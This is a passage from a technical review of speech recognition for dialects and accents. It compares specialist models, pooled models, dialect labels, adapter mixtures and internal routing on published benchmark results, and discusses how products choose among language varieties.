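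These results do not show that dialect labels are useless, because Wifaq did not report a version of its system that used them. Sabaa's separate adapters beat its own pooled adapter but came eighth, so a team can gain from specialising and still do far worse than a competitor with more data and several recognisers.

On the mixed-dialect test, where nobody had labels, Almajai combined five Whisper recognisers and reached 46.7%, while the runner-up reached 44.7% with a single off-the-shelf recogniser from the company Cohere. Almajai's pooled adapter from the eight-country test did worse on this speech than unadapted Whisper. It had adapted to badly degraded audio, and specialist models built from it might fail on ordinary recordings in the same way.

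A third test in the contest covered Tunisian speech with frequent switches into French and English. The three best systems had error rates between 14.4% and 14.5%, compared with 88.6% for unadapted Whisper. The test included only one dialect, so it did not test routing between dialects, but it does show that a single adapted model can handle switches within a sentence. In Almajai's practice data, a third of the words were in Latin script, and the best single model got 12.5% of them wrong, compared with 20.2% of the words in Arabic script.

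### Thousands of hours per dialect

For GigaSpeech 3, Liu and colleagues gathered thousands of hours of training speech for each dialect, whereas Almajai had less than three. They trained a labelling model for each of five Arabic dialects, using 51 to 63 hours of professionally transcribed speech per dialect along with untranscribed speech. Each model then transcribed web audio from channels matched to its dialect, and about 39,000 hours remained after filtering. No channel supplied both training and test recordings, which makes it less likely that the models were tested on speakers or programmes from their training data.

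The next table shows results by dialect for the specialists and for the single model, which also covers MSA. Each specialist receives only speech in its own dialect. "Guessed" means the single model predicts the dialect token, and "given" means it receives the true one.

| Dialect (WER in %) | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Specialists | Single model, guessed | Single model, given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | 47.11 | 33.64 | 36.78 | 35.29 |
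| Egyptian | 37.12 | 29.32 | 32.80 | 29.16 |
| Iraqi | 28.54 | 29.99 | 28.85 | 27.84 |
| Saudi | 16.56 | 12.12 | 12.81 | 12.62 |
| Syrian | 13.76 | 14.25 | 16.33 | 13.18 |
| Average | 28.62 | 23.86 | 25.51 | 23.62 |

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had the best average of 15 outside systems, which included several commercial services. Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 31.3%, Microsoft's Azure 34.3%, ElevenLabs Scribe v2 36.3%, Deepgram Nova 3 42.8% and GPT-4o Transcribe 51.2%. The local models have a large lead over these services, but not on every dialect, as Qwen beat them on Iraqi and Syrian. Qwen also beat the single model on both dialects when that model had to guess the dialect, so a company serving mainly Syrian customers would have had little reason to build a local model.

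Algerian speakers had the most to gain, since almost every system served them worst or second worst. Their specialist's error rate was 13.5 points lower than Qwen's and 10.6 points lower than that of Gemini, the best outside system for Algerian. The gap between the best-served and worst-served dialects was 33 points with Qwen, 24 with the single model that guesses the dialect, and under 22 with the specialists. The single model's error rate for Syrian speakers was 2.6 points higher than Qwen's, so it too fails to improve recognition for everyone.

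When given the true dialect, the single model did better than the specialists on Iraqi and Syrian, worse on Algerian and Saudi, and almost the same on Egyptian. With thousands of hours of speech per dialect, much of the benefit seems to come from the matched data and the dialect label, and little from keeping the models separate.

But the models differ in more than design. Extra refinement alone lowered the error rates of the Saudi and Syrian specialists by 1.0 and 0.7 points, enough to hide or create the quarter-point difference between the two averages.

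Liu and colleagues never tested specialists with guessed labels, so the specialists' lead over the single model that guesses (23.86% against 25.51%) does not show that specialists are better in practice.

### Drift towards the standard language

Most of the single model's identification errors are dialect utterances labelled as MSA. It makes this error on between 16% and 31% of each dialect's utterances, but recognises MSA itself 98.8% of the time. The table shows how often it chooses the right dialect, how many points of WER its wrong guesses add, and how accuracy varies with utterance length.

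| Dialect | Right label | Labelled MSA | WER added by guessing | Right, under 3 s | Right, 3 to 10 s | Right, 10 s or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | 64% | 30% | 1.49 | 40% | 85% | 99% |
| Egyptian | 63% | 31% | 3.64 | 66% | 62% | 54% |
| Iraqi | 74% | 16% | 1.01 | 52% | 85% | 97% |
| Saudi | 58% | 30% | 0.19 | 8% | 76% | 64% |
| Syrian | 60% | 19% | 3.15 | 24% | 62% | 61% |

The identifier is least accurate on Saudi speech, yet its mistakes hardly affect the Saudi transcripts. Egyptian transcripts suffer the most, even though the identifier is more accurate on Egyptian speech. In the break-even formula, guessing the dialect instead of knowing it adds (1 − a)(g + c) points of WER, where a is the identifier's accuracy, g the matched gain and c the mismatch cost. Dividing the added WER by the share of wrong labels gives g + c, about 10 points for Egyptian and half a point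 for Saudi. The estimate is rough because it assumes that mislabelled utterances contain an average number of words. Much of the Saudi test speech may be close to MSA, in which case a wrong label would do little harm.

The break-even accuracy can't be calculated from these results because they include only the sum of g and c, not the separate values. It is unclear whether Egyptian speakers are better off with a model that guesses their dialect or one that ignores it.

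Studies of other languages have found similar losses from wrong labels. *Jointly Improving Dialect Identification and ASR in Indian Languages* (2026) describes a model that also writes a dialect label before the words. Its WER was 17.4% on utterances it labelled correctly and 21.9% on those it mislabelled. Unclear speech probably accounts for some of the difference, since it is harder both to label and to transcribe. In *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (2026), a model with internal experts for different English accents had a WER of 5.2% when it received the true accent and 5.5% to 5.8% when it did not.

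Short utterances were especially hard to label. About a third of the dialect utterances in Liu and colleagues' test lasted less than three seconds, a length the Voxlect tests of dialect identifiers had left out. The model labelled 69% of the short Saudi utterances, 62% of the short Syrian ones and 52% of the short Algerian ones as MSA. A phrase of two or three words may contain nothing that distinguishes the dialect from MSA.

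Identification accuracy on Egyptian was lower for longer utterances, and accuracy on Syrian stopped improving at around 61%. The long utterances were different recordings from the short ones, and perhaps more formal, so these results do not show that longer input makes an identifier less accurate. Liu and colleagues did not measure WER by length, but errors on short utterances may do little harm, since the model mislabeled 92% of the short Saudi utterances and Saudi speakers as a whole lost only 0.19 points.

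### Test sets where the true label did not help

Liu and colleagues then tested the same models on three existing collections: MASC, Casablanca and SADA (a set of Saudi television recordings). On average, the single model outperformed the specialists, and it did slightly better when it guessed the dialect than when given the true label.

| Test set (WER in %) | Specialists | Single model, guessed | Single model, given |
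|---|---|---|---|
| MASC, Algerian | 49.57 | 40.17 | 43.59 |
| MASC, Egyptian | 34.04 | 26.88 | 29.47 |
| MASC, Iraqi | 37.01 | 30.46 | 32.72 |
| MASC, Syrian | 21.33 | 15.44 | 17.53 |
| MASC, Saudi | 21.23 | 23.08 | 22.81 |
| Casablanca, Algerian | 50.06 | 51.37 | 50.71 |
| Casablanca, Egyptian | 37.34 | 41.29 | 37.76 |
| SADA, Saudi | 24.54 | 26.87 | 26.48 |
| Average | 34.39 | 31.95 | 32.63 |

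The Algerian part of MASC is only a few minutes long. Without it, the true label makes the single model 0.3 points worse on average, which is close to no effect, instead of 0.7 points worse.

The ranking of the methods varies between test sets, which the average doesn't show. On the first four sets, the single model does best when it guesses the dialect, next best with the true label, and the specialists come last. On the other four, the order is reversed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the small test sets and the model's calibration on unfamiliar recordings may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that speakers in the first four sets often use something close to MSA, so their country label doesn't match their speech. A specialist or a true country label would then push the output towards the dialect, while a model that guesses can choose MSA. Djanibekov and colleagues found this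 kind of mismatch when they listened to their Syrian test recordings.

Knowing where a speaker comes from is not always enough to route them well. On the first four sets, a router that knew every speaker's nationality would have chosen the specialists, which did 6 to 9 points worse than the single model. On Casablanca, which consists of conversational speech, the same router would have chosen well.

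Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser with 1.7 billion weights, on their data. This lowered its average WER for the five dialects on the original test recordings from 41.7% to 31.2% when it guessed the dialect and to 26.2% when it received the true one. Receiving the true dialect instead of guessing it therefore reduced WER by 5 points for this model, compared with 1.9 for the smaller one trained from scratch. Dialect labels are not necessarily less useful to a large pre-trained model, although part of this difference may arise because the larger model guessed the dialect less accurately.

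### What a router for these specialists would have to achieve

The results give a rough target for the experiment that Liu and colleagues did not run. Suppose a router chose the wrong dialect for about 36% of utterances, as often as their single model does. The specialists' average error rate would be 23.86% with perfect routing, and it would rise by 0.36 points for every point that a wrong specialist adds compared with the right one. The average would stay below the single model's 25.51% only if a wrong specialist added no more than about 4.6 points.

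Almajai's specialists would meet that limit, since the wrong one is on average about 3.3 points worse than the right one. But those specialists are adapters that share a base model and a pooled starting point, while Liu and colleagues trained each of theirs from scratch on a single dialect, which may make their accuracy drop more on other dialects. In Djanibekov and colleagues' tests, where each specialist was a fully fine-tuned model, the average wrong specialist was about 23 points worse than the right one for Saudi speakers. With a gap that large, routing would do worse than the single model unless the identifier were right more than 90% of the time.

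## Experiments with designs between routing and one model

A system can use dialect information without sending each utterance to a single specialist. Developers have run several recognisers and chosen among their transcripts, given the dialect label to one shared model, combined specialists using weights, and built networks that use different internal parts for different inputs. Most of these designs beat a plain pooled model in tests, and a few also beat specialists matched to the speaker's true dialect.

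### Choosing among several transcripts

A system with several specialist recognisers can run all of them and keep the transcript that scores best. Kamper and Niesler (2011), in *Multi-accent speech recognition of Afrikaans, Black and White varieties*, tested this on South African English telephone speech, with 5.5 to 7 hours of training data per accent. Each recogniser scored how well its transcript fitted the sound, and the system kept the transcript with the higher score. They paired White South African English first with the fairly similar Afrikaans-accented English, and then with the less similar Black South African English.

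| Pair | Pooled model, words right | Specialists, true accent | Specialists, higher score | Utterances given the matching specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar accents | 82.97% | 82.62% | 82.97% | 80.2% |
| Different accents | 74.74% | 74.84% | 74.18% | 93.3% |

With the similar accents, the system sent a fifth of the utterances to the specialist for the other accent, yet the transcripts were slightly better than when it routed by the speaker's true accent. With the different accents, it misrouted far fewer utterances, but accuracy was lower than with true-accent routing. Choosing once per speaker instead of once per utterance removed that loss, because the system then identified every speaker's accent correctly. With the similar accents, the same change raised identification accuracy to 92%, but word accuracy fell slightly to 82.74%.

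The gain from "wrong" choices was only about 20 words in 6,000 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the loss on the different accents was significant. Neither set of specialists did noticeably better than the pooled model.

*Selection and Combination of Hypotheses for Dialectal Speech Recognition* (Soto, Siohan and colleagues, 2016) used far more data, with three million utterances from Google users for each of four Arabic dialects. The recogniser for the matching dialect had the lowest WER on every test set, but another dialect's recogniser did better on many individual utterances. The table shows the results for dictation.

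| Dialect (WER in %) | Matching recogniser | Software's choice of four | Best of four, chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 37.4 | 35.4 | 26.9 |
| Gulf | 29.4 | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| Levantine | 33.7 | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Maghrebi | 38.4 | 33.7 | 24.6 |

The hindsight column exaggerates what better selection could achieve. Even four equally suitable recognisers make different chance mistakes, and hindsight always picks the luckiest.

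A small neural network made the actual choice. Its inputs included each recogniser's confidence, the number of words in each transcript, how much the transcripts differed, and the words themselves. Across dictation and voice search, it lowered the average WER from 32.3% to 29.9%, a little under a quarter of the gain possible with hindsight. WER did not rise on any test set, and it fell most for Maghrebi, which had the highest error rate in dictation.

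Soto and colleagues also tried to assemble a transcript word by word from all four outputs. This has more potential in theory, but it reached only about 31.3%. They trained and tested the selection network on different parts of the same collections, so it might choose less well on new recordings.

### Compressing specialists into one model

Running four recognisers on every utterance takes about four times the computing, and all four have to stay in memory. In *Towards Acoustic Model Unification Across Dialects* (2016), Elfeky, Bastani and colleagues tried to get the benefit of specialists from one model. They trained Egyptian, Gulf and Levantine specialists on about 2,000 hours of speech each. For every short slice of audio, each specialist gave a probability for each possible speech sound. They then took a weighted average of these probabilities and trained a new model to reproduce it,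 a technique called distillation.

The distilled model had an average WER of 28.6%, compared with 29.8% for a pooled model and 28.8% for the specialists on their own dialects. It beat the pooled model on all six test sets. Its WER was 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than the specialists' on Gulf and Levantine, but more than 2 points lower on Egyptian, where even the pooled model did better than the specialist. Elfeky and colleagues could not explain the Egyptian result, and without that result the distilled model would be slightly worse than the specialists overall.

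They also trained a pooled model to identify the dialect as a side task, hoping to make it more sensitive to dialect differences. This lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

### Giving one model the dialect label

A year later, another Google team built a single model that beat specialists on every dialect tested. Li, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Dialect Speech Recognition with a Single Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, used about 40,000 hours of voice searches in seven varieties of English. Each specialist was a copy of a model trained on the pooled data, then fine-tuned on one variety. Training the pooled model for a similar number of extra steps did not improve it, so the specialists' lead over it came from specialising.

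| Variety (WER in %) | Training utterances | Pooled | Specialists | Token before the text | Token after the text | Label in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.7 million | 10.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| India | 8.6 million | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Britain | 4.8 million | 12.9 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| South Africa | 2.4 million | 12.7 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
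| Australia | 2.4 million | 12.8 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| Nigeria and Ghana | 2.1 million | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Kenya | 1.4 million | 19.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| Average | | 17.1 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 15.0 |

In the last column, the model receives the true label as a list d of zeros with a single 1 marking the dialect. Roughly, a layer that would otherwise compute f(Wx + b) from its input x computes

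f(Wx + Vd + b),

where V is a set of learned weights and f is a non-linear function. The label therefore shifts the values inside each layer by an amount specific to the dialect. Such a shift isn't enough for the linear classifiers that Dwork and colleagues studied, but in a network with many layers, a shift before a non-linear step can switch later features on or off, so the same sound can lead to different letters. The added weights are few. Feeding the label to the encoder alone took 160,000, in a model of 60.6 million.

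This model had a lower WER than the specialists for all seven varieties. It reduced the highest WER, for Nigeria and Ghana, by 2.1 points to 31.3%, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst varieties from 23.7 to 22.2 points. It passes all three tests of equity, though the WER for Nigeria and Ghana is still more than three times the American one.

The column with the token after the text may matter more for a real product, because that model needs no dialect label in use. It outputs the dialect token after the transcript, so a wrong prediction can't affect the words. On average, it still beat specialist models that were given the true dialect, losing only on Indian English. When the token comes first, a wrong prediction influences everything that follows, and much of the advantage disappeared.

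Li and colleagues also deliberately gave the model wrong dialect labels. The results were most distinctive for Indian English. Error rates hardly changed for the Kenyan group or the combined Nigerian and Ghanaian group, and speakers in both did slightly better with the South African label than with their own. The model seems to have learned strong adjustments only for varieties with plenty of data and otherwise relied on what all varieties share. For dialects with little data, this limits both the harm from a wrong label and the benefit of a correct one.

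Part of the benefit came from spelling. Without a label in the decoder, the model sometimes wrote "color" on the British test. With the British label, it always wrote "colour", and with the American label it switched back to "color". A British user would welcome the change, but it lowers WER without improving speech recognition.

### Where to put the label

Newer experiments differ on the best position for the dialect token. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Aware Modeling and Conditioning for Low-Resource Taiwanese Hakka Speech Processing*, trained a model from scratch on 74 hours of speech in three Hakka dialects. The character error rate was 5.6% with no token, 10.5% with a token in front, 5.4% with one at the end, and 2.7% with one after every character. In the Telugu study by Yadavalli and colleagues, the token worked best in front.

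The large gain from repeated tokens is hard to attribute to dialect. When Peng and colleagues forced the model to use a wrong dialect token every time, it still made fewer character errors than the model without tokens. Correct tokens reduced errors further, but the repetition must also help in some way other than identifying the dialect. The test set had only one speaker for each of the three dialects, so the model may not do as well with other Hakka speakers.

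A model can also receive dialect information in a less rigid form than a label. *Jointly Improving Dialect Identification and ASR in Indian Languages* compares a leading dialect token with numerical dialect features that the model combines with the encoder's output. On utterances whose dialect the token-based model had guessed wrongly, the features reduced WER by about 5% in relative terms. Even a correct label can be too rigid. The Arabic model of Djanibekov and colleagues did better with inferred dialect tokens than with supplied ones.

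### Mixing specialists by weight

Blending specialists instead of choosing one has had mixed results. *Occam's Adaptation* (Grace and Bastani, 2018) compared 12 ways of taking weighted mixtures of dialect-specific components, training on up to 40,000 hours of speech. Adding the dialect label to the model's input was more accurate than any of them and used fewer parameters. In most cases, it also beat separate models for each dialect.

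Mixing looks better when data is scarce. Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, worked with English read aloud by native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. They trained one adapter per accent for the encoder of Whisper-small, on less than three hours of speech each, and one shared adapter for the decoder. With n accents, the blended weights for a speaker with accent j are

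W′ = W + α·[p·BⱼAⱼ + ((1 − p)/(n − 1))·Σ BᵢAᵢ],

where W is the original weight matrix, BᵢAᵢ is the change made by the adapter for accent i, the sum covers every accent except j, and p is the weight on the matching adapter. Setting p = 1 uses the matching adapter alone. With p = 1/n, all adapters count equally, so the system doesn't need to know the accent.

| System, accent unknown | WER on accented English | WER on native English audiobooks |
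|---|---|---|
| Unadapted Whisper-small | 13.77% | 5.78% |
| All weights fine-tuned on six accents | 12.21% | 7.90% |
| One adapter for six accents, larger version | 13.48% | 7.16% |
| One adapter for six accents, smaller version | 12.32% | 6.32% |
| Six adapters mixed equally, larger version | 11.77% | 5.95% |
| Six adapters mixed equally, smaller version | 11.77% | 5.81% |

The larger adapters change four matrices in each attention block (the part of a layer that combines information across the recording), and the smaller ones change two. Mixing lowered the error rate by 1.7 points compared with the larger shared adapter, but by only 0.55 compared with the smaller one. The 0.55-point reduction is the fairer estimate because the larger shared adapter barely improved on unadapted Whisper. The mixture also harmed recognition of native speech much less than full fine-tuning did, so a service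 could adopt it with little risk to its existing users.

Knowing the speaker's accent helped only when the system also used the adapters for other accents. The matching adapter alone did worse than an equal mixture of all six. Giving the matching adapter half the weight and the other five 10% each worked best. Bagat and colleagues also tried having the network learn the weights, but this didn't improve the results. Their findings fit the theory of Dwork and colleagues, in which other groups' data should get a weight between zero and one when a group has little data of its own.

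An equal mixture worked much worse for Almajai, perhaps because those adapters all started from one pooled adapter that already contained what the dialects shared. Bagat and colleagues trained each accent's adapter separately, so averaging them also combined what each had learned about the recordings and about second-language English in general.

Researchers have since applied the mixture after recognition. *Mixture of LoRA Experts with Multi-Modal and Multi-Granularity LLM Generative Error Correction* (2025) describes a language model that corrects the recogniser's output using accent-specific adapters, with a router that determines how to combine them.

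### Networks that route internally

In a mixture of experts, some layers of a network contain several blocks, called experts, and a small router inside the network selects which of them process the audio. The router and the experts train together, so the router can learn to select the experts that improve the transcript, even if that selection doesn't match the dialect label.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *DialectMoE*, trained such a model on 28.5 hours each of Sichuan and Yunnan speech, after pre-training on Mandarin. Each layer had four experts, none of them assigned to a dialect. A separate encoder, trained to tell dialects apart, supplied extra information to the routers. The researchers tested the model on the two training dialects and on two that were not in its training data, Henan and Hubei.

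*Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* describes a model with one expert for each of five accents of English: Australian, Canadian, English, Scottish and American. The first of two training stages adds 2 to the router's score for the expert that matches the speaker's accent. If all five scores were otherwise equal, this would raise that expert's share from 20% to about 65%. Each expert also produces a rough transcript, and training penalises the router for giving weight to experts whose transcripts are poor. The second stage drops the accent labels, so the router's choice depends on transcript quality alone.

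*Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (Dahal, Guragain and colleagues, 2026) uses no accent labels. It has a small adapter for each type of sound: vowels, stops such as "p", fricatives such as "f", affricates such as "ch", nasals such as "m", and a last group that includes "l" and "r". The router picks two adapters for every slice of audio. During training, it combines its own scores with the predictions of a separate program that recognises speech sounds. The idea is that speakers with different accents may alter the same sounds in similar ways.

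The next table compares each design with a simpler model. It gives character error rates for the Chinese dialects and word error rates for English, all in percent.

| Design | Simpler model | Accents or dialects in training, before and after | Absent from training, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialectMoE | pooled model, half the size | 12.9 → 10.9 | 44.8 → 35.2 |
| Accent experts, large version | pooled model, slightly smaller | 6.9 → 5.5 | 17.3 → 12.5 |
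| Accent experts, 600 hours of speech | pooled model of equal size | 3.53 → 3.10 | 9.52 → 8.65 |
| Phonetic experts | one shared adapter | 11.3 → 10.4 | 11.4 → 10.0 |

All of these designs helped speakers whose variety was missing from the training data, which a set of specialist models can't reliably do. The large accent-expert model lowered error rates for all 14 accents tested, and the highest rate, for Singapore, fell from 24.2% to 17.9%. Comparing models of equal size gives a more cautious estimate of a 12% relative reduction for familiar accents and 9% for new ones.

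It is unclear how much DialectMoE improves recognition of unfamiliar dialects. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the pooled model's error rates on Henan and Hubei both match another system's to two decimal places, so one system's pair of figures may be a copying mistake. Dialect information also seems to explain little of the gain. A version whose routers used only speech had error rates of 35.2% on Henan and 38.7% on Hubei, and adding the dialect encoder's output to the routers lowered each by less than 2 points. The full model still got a third of the characters in Henan speech wrong.

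The phonetic experts may not work for the reason their designers give. The program that identifies speech sounds chose the correct group out of six for only 36% of the slices of accented speech. Dahal and colleagues argue that the learned part of the router makes up for this, but they did not test a mixture whose experts had no assigned sounds, so some of the gain could come from having six adapters instead of one. The paper's two main tables also give very different error rates for the unadapted model, 30.8% and 17.9%, so the results for familiar and unfamiliar accents are not directly comparable.

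An internal router can work well without identifying accents well. In a version of the accent-expert model trained on 600 hours, the router ranked the matching expert first 72% of the time after the first stage of training and 66% after the second. Yet in the large version, the second stage lowered WER by 0.3 points on familiar accents and 1.7 on new ones. The router often sent Canadians to the American expert and Scots to the English one. After the second stage, forcing it to use the true accent would have lowered WER by only 0.16 points.

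### Computing cost, labels and wrong guesses

No study has compared all four designs on the same recordings, but their results suggest different uses.

| Design | Extra computing | Label needed in use | Dialects absent from training | Harm from a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among transcripts | every recogniser runs each time | no | not tested | the speaker gets another recogniser's whole transcript |
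| Label inside one model | almost none | yes, unless the model predicts it | similar to a model without labels | greater for distinctive dialects with much data |
| Adapters mixed by weight | none with equal weights | optional | similar to one shared adapter | none with equal weights |
| Internal routing | more memory, little extra time | no | 6% to 28% fewer errors | small on average |

The entry on absent dialects for labelled models comes from the Arabic tests by Djanibekov and colleagues.

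Memory use varies widely among the internal routers. DialectMoE has 93.8 million weights, about twice as many as the pooled model, while the phonetic experts add less than 5%. Processing time depends mainly on how many experts run. DialectMoE took 0.68 seconds per recording with one active expert and 1.46 seconds with all four. The extra experts brought almost no improvement.

An operator with reliable labels can add them to a pooled model. This requires little overhead, and it beat specialist models in the largest of these experiments. Without labels, a token after the text or an internal router is safer than a token before the text. Mixing adapters equally suits a team with only a few hours of speech per accent, and the operator can give one adapter more weight for users who state their accent. If a user picks the wrong accent and its adapter gets half the weight, the adapter for their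 actual accent still contributes 10%, though Bagat and colleagues did not test how much accuracy that preserves.

### Second-language accents and native dialects

The evidence for mixed adapters and phonetic experts comes entirely from second-language speakers reading the same set of English sentences. They differ in pronunciation but not in words, grammar or spelling. Native dialects can differ in all of these. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the Hakka verb in "he is angry" has different written forms and unrelated pronunciations in the Sixian and Hailu dialects.

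This matters most for the decoder, which learns which words tend to follow one another. Bagat and colleagues found no benefit from accent-specific adapters in the decoder, as expected when everyone reads the same sentences. Li and colleagues, working with native and regional varieties of English, found that giving the label to the decoder alone helped nearly as much (an average WER of 15.6%) as giving it to the encoder alone (15.5%). Using accent-specific adapters only in the encoder might therefore miss much of what distinguishes a dialect. Experts for vowels or fricatives are also unlikely to help much with a missing verb or a local pronoun.

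Second-language accents may be a reasonable guide for pronunciation alone. The large accent-expert model reduced errors by 39% for Welsh speakers and 38% for speakers from Hong Kong, though neither group was in its training data. The Welsh test had only 219 clips, however, and both tests used sentences that volunteers read aloud, so they provide little evidence of how the design would handle dialect words in conversation.

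## Products in use: language menus, location and automatic selection

Google's voice search once had a separate recogniser for each major dialect. Users chose their dialect from a menu on their phone, but many requests went to the wrong recogniser. Most of the large companies now offer a single model for many varieties and treat the language setting as a hint. Software from Apple, Microsoft and Amazon still uses parts of the older design.

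### Google's menu

In *Multi-Dialectical Languages Effect on Speech Recognition: Too Much Choice Can Hurt*, Elfeky, Moreno and Soto measured how often Google's language menu failed. At the time, Google had four recognisers for Arabic, five for Spanish and eight for English, three of them still in development. Users chose a language and country from a long list. "English (UK)" led to the British recogniser, while "Arabic (Saudi Arabia)" and "Arabic (Qatar)" both led to the Gulf one.

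Google had a good reason to keep the Arabic recognisers apart, because each did best on its own dialect.

| Recogniser (WER in %) | Egyptian speech | Gulf speech | Levantine speech | Maghrebi speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 34.0 | 28.2 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| Gulf | 39.0 | 22.1 | 26.3 | 41.6 |
| Levantine | 47.8 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 47.5 |
| Maghrebi | 51.1 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 26.3 |

Choosing the wrong recogniser added only 0.6 points to the error rate for a Levantine speaker who got the Gulf one, but at least 15 points for any Maghrebi speaker.

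Almost 60% of the Arabic requests from Egypt went to the Gulf recogniser. If those requests resembled the test recordings, this alone raised the average error rate in Egypt by about 3 points. Only 20% of the requests that reached the Egyptian recogniser came from Egypt. In Yemen, where Elfeky and colleagues expected Gulf Arabic, most requests went to the Egyptian recogniser. Almost 70% of Spanish requests from Mexico also went to a recogniser other than the Mexican one, and more than 20% of the requests to the recogniser for Spain came from Latin America.

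The likely explanation is that many users never chose a dialect. Most phones sold in Egypt came from the United Arab Emirates with "Arabic (UAE)" already selected, and phones in Mexico may have come with US Spanish. The order of the menu seems to have mattered too. Afrikaans was listed first, and almost 99% of the requests to its recogniser came from outside South Africa, with Brazil, the United States and India accounting for more than 40% of its traffic. Elfeky and colleagues inferred these causes from the traffic, but it is hard to think of another reason for so many Afrikaans requests from Brazil.

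### Choosing by country

Elfeky and colleagues then tested whether Google could do better by ignoring the menu and using the country a request came from. They ran 12 experiments, each on requests from one country that had gone to a recogniser for another country's dialect. They transcribed each request again with the recogniser for the local dialect. At least three people listened to each recording and chose the better transcript, or neither.

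The recogniser for the country a request came from won more comparisons than it lost in nine of the 12 experiments. The raters came from both places concerned, to test whether the speakers were travellers or expatriates who had chosen the right dialect. Egyptians and Saudis, for example, judged the requests from Egypt that had gone to the Gulf recogniser. Both groups preferred the Egyptian recogniser, which suggests that most of the speakers were Egyptian.

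The experiments compare two ways of choosing a specialist model but include no pooled model, so they don't show that Google needed to choose at all. In Google's later experiments with English, a single model did better than specialists matched to the speaker's true dialect.

The three exceptions came from South Africa and Latin America. The South African English recogniser had a very high error rate, so the American or British one worked better for South Africans. Elfeky and colleagues found the Latin American exceptions when they compared all five Spanish recognisers.

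| Recogniser (WER in %) | Latin American speech | Argentine speech | Speech from Spain | Mexican speech | US speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 25.5 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Argentine | 27.3 | 27.0 | 23.3 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Spain | 24.5 | 29.6 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Mexican | 23.0 | 28.9 | 19.1 | 10.6 | 15.3 |
| US | 24.4 | 30.1 | 20.9 | 13.7 | 12.3 |

The Latin American recogniser came fourth out of five on Latin American speech. In a further rating test on 500 live requests, the Mexican recogniser won 79 comparisons, lost 54 and tied the rest. Google decided to drop the Latin American recogniser and use the Mexican one everywhere in Latin America except Argentina.

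A correct label therefore doesn't help when the specialist it selects is poor. An operator has to compare every specialist with the alternatives on speech from its intended users, as the Kuwaiti results of Djanibekov and colleagues also showed. In the Spanish table, the dialect-average WER is 17.2% with the best recogniser for each group and 19.4% with the Mexican recogniser for everyone. The increase is largest for speakers from Spain, at 5.8 points.

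### Whom location fails

A rule based on location misroutes the same people every time, whereas a dialect identifier's mistakes vary from recording to recording. A Moroccan living in Dubai would always get the Gulf recogniser, which by Google's figures means a WER of about 42% instead of 26%. For this group, the rule's accuracy in the break-even formula is zero, however well the rule works for the country as a whole. Elfeky and colleagues' ratings combine all the requests from a country, so they can't show such losses.

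Linguistic minorities who have lived in a country for generations have the same problem, as do speakers of social dialects, which vary by community more than by region. A speaker of African American English and a speaker of another variety may live in the same building, so even an exact address would not show which variety each one speaks. A more precise location could help with regional dialects such as Newcastle's, but many city dwellers speak something closer to the standard, as Yadavalli and colleagues found in their Telugu recordings.

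An operator could use location as the default and let users change it. This works only if the software records whether a person chose the setting. In Google's logs, "Arabic (UAE)" on an Egyptian's phone usually reflected where the importer bought the phone, but on the phone of an Emirati in Cairo it could be a real preference. Overriding the setting for both would help the Egyptian but harm the Emirati.

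### What a language setting does now

Speech services usually label a variety with a locale, a code for a language and a region, such as en-GB for British English. In many current products the code does not select a separate recogniser, although it looks like an entry in Google's old menu.

Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* describes one model with many locales, including four fully released English locales and 18 Arabic ones in preview. Developers can condition the model on the locales they expect, or set the language to "auto" so that it detects the dominant language. The newer Gemini 3.5 Transcribe detects the language by default, but Google advises developers to supply a language code if they know it, because this improves accuracy. According to Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, the model already works in the Gemini app and in Rambler, an Android voice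 feature.

A language hint is useful only if the right code is available. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has one Arabic code, for Egypt, so a Moroccan speaker can't select their own dialect. Its Spanish codes are for Latin America and the United States, but Google's sample program uses the code for Spain, which is missing from the list of supported languages. The Chirp 3 list uses ar-IQ, normally the code for Iraqi Arabic, for Central Kurdish.

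A model can also transcribe languages other than the one specified. The GDELT Project's *Google's Chirp & Truly Multilingual Global Speech Transcription* describes a test of the first version of Chirp on a Chinese television broadcast from 2023. The language code specified only Chinese, but the model also transcribed the English and Arabic in the programme. The test covered one recording and used an old version of the model, and switching between languages is easier to notice than switching between dialects.

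Meta takes a similar approach with Muse Voice Transcribe. It says it trained this single model on more than 70 languages and had validated it for 25 at launch (IANS, *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages*, 2026). Developers can bias the model towards a language to improve accuracy. Smaller companies are moving the same way. AssemblyAI tells customers they need no dialect code, since the general code for French covers Quebec as well as France. Speechmatics uses selectable language packs for its Standard and Enhanced models, but its Melia 1 and Oak 1 models need no language selection and take codes only as hints. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show that every dialect gets equally good transcripts.

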